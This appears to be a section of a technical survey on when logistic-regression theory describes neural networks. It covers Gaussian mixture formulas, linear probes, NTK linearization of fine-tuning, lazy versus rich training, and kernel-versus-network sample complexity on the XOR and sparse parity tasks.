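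One remedy is to give each class its own Gaussian cluster. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) proved exact formulas for any fixed number of clusters, with arbitrary means and covariances and a broad range of convex losses and penalties. The formulas cover multiclass softmax regression. For round clusters of equal size with random centres, the separation threshold κ falls as the number of classes grows, because each class then has fewer examples and is easier to separate from the others. The earlier finding that a very strong ridge penalty works best does not always hold. In an example where the two clusters had different covariances, a moderate penalty was best.

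### Tests on real images

Loureiro and colleagues tested these formulas on MNIST, separating even digits from odd ones, and on Fashion-MNIST, separating clothes from accessories. They measured the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class and put them into the formulas to predict the test error and training loss of ridge-penalized logistic regression. The predictions agreed well with fits to the actual images, including when the images first passed through a frozen random layer. Earlier predictions that modeled all the data as a single Gaussian had worked for least-squares regression but were considerably off for classification.

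Modelling each class as a single Gaussian cloud doesn't always predict the error correctly. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression with a lasso penalty to predict whether a diamond costs more than $3,000, with n = 512 and p = 256. They smoothed real sales data and added noise features. The mixture formulas correctly predicted the error on data simulated from the fitted mixture, but not on the diamond data. Ten clouds per class still left a visible gap, whereas the formula that uses the actual distribution of w̄·x was accurate.

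A Gaussian approximation also got the distribution of the scores and the error rate wrong on MNIST when Yaakoubi and colleagues put the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. Their own formula matched both. It is hard to tell in advance when the approximation will fail. A class made of two digits might well contain two distinct clusters, which could explain the failure here, but a single Gaussian per class worked for Loureiro and colleagues, whose classes contained five digits each.

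The evidence on CIFAR-10 concerns the shape of the error curves, not their exact values. *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems* (d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues) derives formulas for random features when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. If the label depends mainly on the high-variance directions, the theory predicts that test error falls sooner as the model grows and ends up lower. It also predicts a large double descent peak for the square loss and little or no peak for the logistic loss.

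They checked this on odd and even MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They reduced each image to its 100 leading principal components and rescaled these to make the informative directions more or less prominent. The curves changed as predicted. So even where universality holds, the covariance matters a great deal, and calculations that assume independent features of equal variance can be very inaccurate for real images.

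Wen and colleagues cite numerical studies in which Gaussian models were remarkably accurate for features taken from trained networks. Loureiro and colleagues recount that networks trained with cross-entropy tend to arrange their features in well-separated clusters, one for each class, which is a reason to expect Gaussian mixtures to work better for classification. The theorems also assume that the feature map doesn't depend on the training examples. This is reasonable if engineers freeze a pretrained network and fit a new last layer to fresh data, but not if they fit it to the same data used to train the inner layers.

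### Text

Language data are further from the theorems' assumptions. In Kunstner and Bach's model, which predicts each word from the previous one, an input has a single nonzero feature, so each score is one weight, not a sum of many terms that could be approximately Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari use similar inputs as a counterexample. One feature, chosen at random, equals √p or −√p, and the others are zero. The features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, like independent standard Gaussian features. If every weight is 1/√p or −1/√p, the score is always 1 or −1, so its average absolute value is 1, compared with 0.80 for Gaussian inputs.

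Counting all the words in a document gives a sum again, but most words are absent from most documents. A rare word that occurs in only one class is like the feature described above, which is usually zero but always indicates the correct class when it is not. Loureiro and colleagues' formulas also keep the number of classes fixed as n and p grow, whereas a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens, many of them rare.

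The examples in a text are not independent either, since neighbouring predictions share most of their context. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Esmaili Mallory and colleagues allows some dependence between examples in ridge-penalized logistic regression. Its main application is data augmentation, where several training examples are altered copies of the same original. This dependence is much simpler than the dependence between words in a document.

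## Fixed features and learned features

Almost every result so far assumes the classifier's features are fixed. This is exactly right when an engineer trains a classifier on top of a frozen network, and roughly right for some fine-tuning. It is usually wrong for a network trained from scratch, and the error can be large. On some simple tasks, a classifier with fixed features needs a number of examples that grows like the square of the number of input variables, while a trained network needs a number that grows almost linearly.

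### Probes on frozen networks

A linear probe is a logistic or softmax regression on the activations of a frozen network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a layer contains, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Chou and colleagues also fit a regularized probe to the network's last hidden layer during training and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the probe does better, the network's final layer isn't making full use of the hidden layer's features.

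The number of features, p, is the width of the layer. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) gives it as 768 for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and 4,096 for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion. With p = 4,096, Cover's count implies that a probe can fit 98% of all possible two-class labelings of 8,000 examples. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the property, and the probe has to be judged by its accuracy on held-out examples. With 20,000 examples, κ is still about 0.2. At that ratio, with Gaussian features and a fairly strong signal, Sur and Candès found that unpenalized weights were 50% too large. So someone who wants to use a probe's probabilities should add a ridge penalty or recalibrate them.

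### Linearizing a network

Logistic regression can also describe a network in which every weight changes, as long as none of the weights changes much. Let θ be the vector of all the weights and θ₀ its value at the start of training. To first order, the network's score is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a nonlinear function of the input x but a linear function of θ. Training this linearized network with the logistic loss is a logistic regression with one feature per weight, plus an offset f(x; θ₀) that stays fixed.

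In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, the score is the sum of aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) over the hidden units. The derivative with respect to the output weight aⱼ is max(0, wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to the inner weights wⱼ is aⱼx if the unit is active and zero otherwise. With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the linearized network has 100 features from the output weights and 100,000 from the inner weights. If we freeze the inner weights at random values and train the output weights, only the first 100 features remain. This is a random features model, like the one Hu and Lu analyzed.

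The dot product of two inputs' gradients is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small gradient step on the example x′ changes the score of x. Apart from the offset, the linearized network's score for x after training is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ, so one can compute the score without listing millions of features. If only the last layer is trained, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' activations in the layer before it.

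### How close fine-tuning comes

Fine-tuning starts from a network that may already be nearly good enough, so its weights may not have to move far. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base with 14 language tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a blank. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, which the model filled with "great" or "terrible". On 12 of the tasks, a kernel method using the pretrained network's gradients did about as well as fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, the kernel method classified 88.3% of film reviews correctly, and fine-tuning 89.0%.

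A kernel can match the accuracy of fine-tuning even if fine-tuning works differently, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the kernel stayed similar during fine-tuning and whether the linearized network achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Eight tasks consistently passed both checks. The thresholds are lenient, and the researchers set them by hand.

The phrasing of the task mattered. Without the blank to fill in, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. The kernel also did poorly at sorting questions by type, scoring 56% to fine-tuning's 80%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which gave the model little information about what to do. Malladi and colleagues have a theory that fits this pattern. If the pretrained model already fills in the blank well, its errors are small, so the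 gradients are small and the weights hardly move.

Larger models show similar signs. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing the original weights and training a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while tuning Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA. Its size changed, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between 0.0008 and 0.018 for three models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

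The kernel's largest eigenvalues dominate the cosine similarity, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. Kowsher and Chen measured the effective rank of such kernels, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, at single token positions in three language models and found values between 1.5 and 5.2. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 100 and fifty of 1, for example, has an effective rank of 1.5. Doubling the fifty small eigenvalues would give a kernel whose cosine similarity to the original is still 0.998. The features that separate difficult examples could therefore change a lot with little effect on the cosine similarity.

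Engineers can also keep fine-tuning closer to the linearized network. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|², which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Without the penalty, the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized networks was 2.8, and accuracy was 91.6%. With λ = 50, the distance fell to 1.7 and accuracy to 89.3%. But with λ = 0.1, the distance was 3.4, higher than without the penalty. The paper's theorems assume the square loss and plain gradient descent. The experimental results suggest that linearization explains only part of what fine-tuning does.

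Kowsher and Chen used the linearized network to predict that fine-tuning needs to send gradients through only the last positions in a text, because in a model that reads from left to right, only those positions depend on nearly all of the text. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on five common-sense tests. Using 50 positions gave the same average accuracy as using all of them (83.1%) and needed 84.6 GB of memory instead of 95.3. In theory, a single position is enough under idealized conditions, but in practice 10 positions gave only 74.4%. Kowsher and Chen attribute the difference to how well training converges in a limited number of steps, and describe the theory as a design guide, not an exact account.

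### Lazy and rich training

The linearization describes lazy training, where the features hardly change, but not rich training. A multiplier α on the network's output can switch between the two. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the score α(uv − 1). It starts at u = v = 1, where the score is zero, and its features are the derivatives αv and αu. Training then raises the score to 5.

With α = 30, uv has to reach 1.17, so each weight grows from 1 to 1.08 and the features change by 8%. The linearized model with the same weights would have a score of 4.8, which is close to the actual score. With α = 0.1, uv has to reach 51, so each weight grows to 7.1, and the linearized model's score would be only 1.2.

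Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) with the same two values of the multiplier α. They trained a network with 200 ReLU units to match a teacher network with three units and two inputs. With α = 0.1, the trained network's inner weights grew and lined up with the teacher's, but with α = 30 they barely moved, even though the loss fell. Kumar and colleagues used the same multiplier in their grokking experiments.

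The effect of a network's width depends on the scale of its output weights. Suppose training has to change the score of a network with m hidden units by 1. If the output weights are of size 1/√m, each unit's output needs to change by only 1/√m, because m such changes, each multiplied by 1/√m, add up to 1. If the output weights are of size 1/m, each unit's output has to change by about 1. With 10,000 units, the required change is 0.01 under the first scaling and 1 under the second.

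As the width goes to infinity, the first scaling leads to lazy training with a constant kernel. The second scaling keeps training rich, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features. Yang and Hu (2021) worked out a version of the second scaling for networks of any depth, which underlies the rules for carrying step sizes over from small networks to large ones.

With the logistic loss, lazy training can't last forever on separable data, because the scores keep growing. In the two-weight model with α = 30, the features have changed by 63% once the score reaches 50. But by then the training loss is about 10⁻²², so in practice training would have ended long before.

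### The sign of a product

The difference between fixed and learned features is easiest to see in a task where only two of d inputs matter. Each input is 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product x₁x₂. This is the XOR problem, the standard example of a task that is not linearly separable.

Logistic regression on the raw inputs learns nothing here. The label is uncorrelated with every input, so at w = 0 the gradient of the expected loss is zero. Because the loss is convex, this is its minimum, and the model gives every example a probability of 50%. Without a bias term, no other linear classifier does better than chance, because x and −x have the same label and opposite scores. (With a bias, a linear classifier can get three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ right, but minimizing the logistic loss doesn't lead to it.)

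If we use all products of two inputs as features, the task becomes linearly separable, since x₁x₂ is now one of the features. But for d = 1,000 there are p = 499,500 such products. Suppose we fit n labels exactly with the shortest weight vector, which gradient descent on the square loss finds when it starts from zero. This vector is the projection of the correct weights onto the span of the training examples' feature vectors. The span has n of the p dimensions, and the products are interchangeable before we see the labels, so on average the projection keeps a fraction n/p of the correct weights' squared length. The accuracy on new inputs is then about Φ(√(n/(p − n))), where Φ is again the Gaussian probability function.

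| Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 69% |
| 250,000 | 84% |
| 400,000 | 98% |

One of the products gives the label, but the method spreads its weight over all of them. A search for a single product that matches every label would need only about 40 examples, because the chance that any of the other 499,499 products also matches 40 random labels is below one in a million. A lasso penalty, which favours sparse weights, also takes advantage of the fact that one product is enough, and it keeps the problem convex.

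This shortcut depends on knowing the coordinates. Rotating the inputs would turn the relevant product into a mixture of many products, and sparsity would no longer help. A method is rotation-invariant if rotating all the inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Kernels that depend only on dot products between inputs are rotation-invariant, and so is gradient descent on a fully connected network whose starting weights have no preferred direction. Comparing the two is fair because neither can exploit the coordinates.

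### Lower bounds for kernels

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove in *Regularization Matters* that the NTK of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network can't learn a version of this task from few examples. The first two inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the other, which is XOR rotated by 45 degrees, and the remaining inputs are random signs. With up to d² examples, every weighted sum of the kernel over the training set has, with high probability, an error rate above some positive constant. Changing the relative scale of the two layers doesn't help.

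Other results show the same problem with other data. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that, for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, learning a component of degree k with a kernel that depends only on the dot product requires dᵏ examples, up to constants and logarithms. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) finds the same restriction to low-degree polynomials for many input distributions and for NTKs of any depth.

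These theorems describe how the required number of examples grows, but their constants can be tiny. For k = 2 and d = 1,000, the threshold in the sphere result is below one example, so the result doesn't rule out any sample size. The table gives a better idea of the actual difficulty at this size.

### How a network finds the two inputs

Four ReLU units are enough to represent the solution, since

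|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

has the same sign as x₁x₂, and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units. Wei and colleagues show that the network with the lowest logistic loss, under a very weak ridge penalty, has a test error of at most order √(d/n). This requires only of order d examples, but it is a statement about the best weights and doesn't show that ordinary training finds them.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that it does when the inputs are random signs. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once on the logistic loss, starting from small weights and using fresh examples at every step. It needs d times a power of ln d examples, and no rotation-invariant algorithm can succeed with fewer, up to logarithmic factors.

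Early in training, all scores are close to zero and the units hardly affect one another. Each unit's weights have a small component in a useful direction, either (1, 1) or (1, −1) in the first two inputs, depending on the sign of its output weight. This component starts at about 1/√d of the length of the unit's weight vector. It grows exponentially during training, while the rest of the weights stay about the same. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, calculate a growth rate of about 0.25 for Gaussian inputs, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. At that rate, the useful component becomes as large as the rest after a time of about 14 for d = 1,000 and 27 for d = 1,000,000.

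The number of steps therefore grows only logarithmically with d, but each step needs a batch of at least about d examples. With a batch of V examples, the random error in the gradient is about 1/√V in each direction, which would swamp a signal of size 1/√d if V were much smaller than d. With batches of about d examples, the total number of examples is d times logarithmic factors. Later, a unit with a large useful component also gets a larger output weight, which makes it grow faster, so a small share of such units can come to dominate the network.

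A kernel method can't do this because it has no way to turn an early hint about the right direction into better features.

With Gaussian inputs, many examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no margin separates the classes. Braun and Imaizumi show that about d examples are still enough, up to logarithmic factors, but their bound on the test loss shrinks only like 1/√(ln ln d). This expression is 0.72 for d = 1,000 and 0.43 for d = 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound multiplies it by an unknown constant. The remaining errors are concentrated near the boundary, since inputs with both |x₁| and |x₂| above a fixed threshold are classified correctly with high probability when d is large.

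Learning features doesn't make every such problem easy. If the label is the product of k inputs, kernels need about dᵏ examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) trains a two-layer network with about dᵏ⁻¹. The training uses the signs of the gradients, and the network's units raise their weighted input to the power k. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the network would still need on the order of a trillion examples.

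### Measured gaps

Experiments on artificial data show the predicted gap. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) used a polynomial of degree 4 that depends on only one of ten inputs. The polynomial's quadratic part accounts for half of its variance. Random features and the linearized network learned only this part, even with 1,000 hidden units. A network with 100 hidden units and a trained first layer learned the whole function.

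The gap between models with fixed features and neural networks varies in size on real data. Simon and colleagues say that models with fixed features often overestimate how much data networks need, citing Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and Vyas and colleagues (2022). Malladi and colleagues recount that kernels of infinitely wide networks with random starting weights did worse than networks on standard tasks but did well on datasets of a few hundred examples. Kernels that use the gradients of a pretrained network do better, coming within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks.

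The gap doesn't always shrink with more data. In Malladi and colleagues' results for SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 8 points with 16 examples per class and by 12 points with 64. On the task of sorting questions by type, the gap fell from 24 points to 15. A pretrained network already contains learned features, so these comparisons measure only what further feature learning adds.

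### What depth adds without nonlinear units

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear units in between. It computes a linear function of the input, so it can't learn the sign of x₁x₂ either. But its score is nonlinear in its weights, which changes how it learns.

Consider one component of the task, whose correct effective weight is c. In linear regression with the square loss ½(c − s)², the weight s follows ds/dt = c − s. It starts at zero and reaches half its final value at t = 0.69, whatever c is. In a two-layer linear network s = uv, and if u and v start out equal, the equation becomes

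ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

Growth is now proportional to s, so a small weight stays small for a long time and then rises quickly. Starting from s = 0.001, a component with c = 1 is half learned at t = 3.5 and one with c = 0.25 at t = 11. At t = 6, the network has learned 99% of the stronger component and 7% of the weaker one. A smaller starting s delays the rise but hardly changes its speed.

The point u = v = 0 is a saddle point. Both gradients vanish there, although the loss is not at its minimum. A convex loss can't have such a point. The long delay in training the two-layer network comes from starting close to one.

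Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues (2014) with showing that whole weight matrices learn in this way, one component after another, strongest first. The exact solution requires tiny steps, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights aligned with the task. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones. The logistic model of rare classes also learns in a fixed order, but without plateaus. A sudden drop after a plateau therefore suggests that progress in each layer multiplies progress in the others, though other causes are possible.

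### What the convex model leaves out

Some phenomena can't occur in logistic regression, or occur only trivially.

*Mode connectivity* is the finding that a path of low loss often connects separately trained networks in weight space. In logistic regression, the convexity of the loss guarantees that the straight line between any two good solutions has low loss.

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Suppose the prompt contains one labelled example (x′, y′) and then a new input x. A sensible guess for the label of x is the sign of y′(x·x′), which involves products of the example and the new input. A logistic regression on the raw prompt can't use the example this way, because changing one entry of x by a given amount always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the example was.

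*Superposition* means that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, by giving them overlapping directions. In logistic regression the features are fixed before training, so training can't produce such an arrangement. The associative memory model used to compare Muon with gradient descent can show how overlapping items interfere, but the researcher has to supply the items' vectors.

### Solvable models that learn features

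Quadratic networks are among the simplest models that learn features, and they are surprisingly close to logistic regression. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, so the score is

Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

The score is linear in the entries of M. With enough hidden units, the network can compute exactly the same functions as a logistic regression on all squares and products of two inputs. What differs is which solution training prefers. *Beyond Linearization* (2019) writes the product x₁x₂ as a difference of two squares,

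x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

so M needs a rank of only 2. For d = 1,000, a symmetric matrix has 500,500 free entries, but one of rank 2 has only about 2,000 degrees of freedom. A ridge penalty on M ignores this structure. Gradient descent on the vectors wⱼ from small starting weights favours it, for the same reason that a deep linear network learns its strongest components first.

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that a quadratic network with only its first layer trained learns XOR with batches of d ln¹⁴ d examples. In the experiments, 20 hidden units were enough. Taken literally, the theorem's batch size is smaller than d² only when d is above about 10²⁴, so the theorem supports the claim about how batch size grows with d, but not a claim about any realistic value of d.

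Penalizing the sum of M's singular values also favours low rank, and it keeps the problem convex. A standard margin argument then bounds the test error by order √(d/n), up to a logarithm, which is the rate that Wei and colleagues found for the best network. The need for d² examples therefore comes from combining fixed features with a ridge penalty, or with gradient descent from zero, and not from convexity itself. But this method requires knowing in advance that products of two inputs are the right features, whereas a ReLU network can be trained without that knowledge.

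In a single-index model, the label depends on the input x only through g(u·x), where u is one unknown direction. Multi-index models allow a few directions, as in XOR, which has two. Once a network has found the directions, learning g is a low-dimensional problem that even a kernel method can solve, so most of the difficulty is in finding the directions.

Glasgow recounts a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(L−1) examples for this, and at least d. Here L is the "leap", roughly the number of new relevant inputs that the network has to learn at once. XOR has a leap of 2, because neither input is informative on its own. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1, because the first term reveals x₁, which then makes x₂ easy to find.

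These models rely on restrictive assumptions. Most have two layers, few relevant directions, and inputs that are Gaussian or random signs. Many proofs also alter the training procedure, for example by training one layer at a time or taking a single large step on the first layer.

The XOR theorems also use fresh examples at every step, so the network never fits a fixed training set. They explain how a network can find good features, but they don't cover what happens when it also memorizes wrong labels. Most of the theory of harmless overfitting still assumes fixed features.
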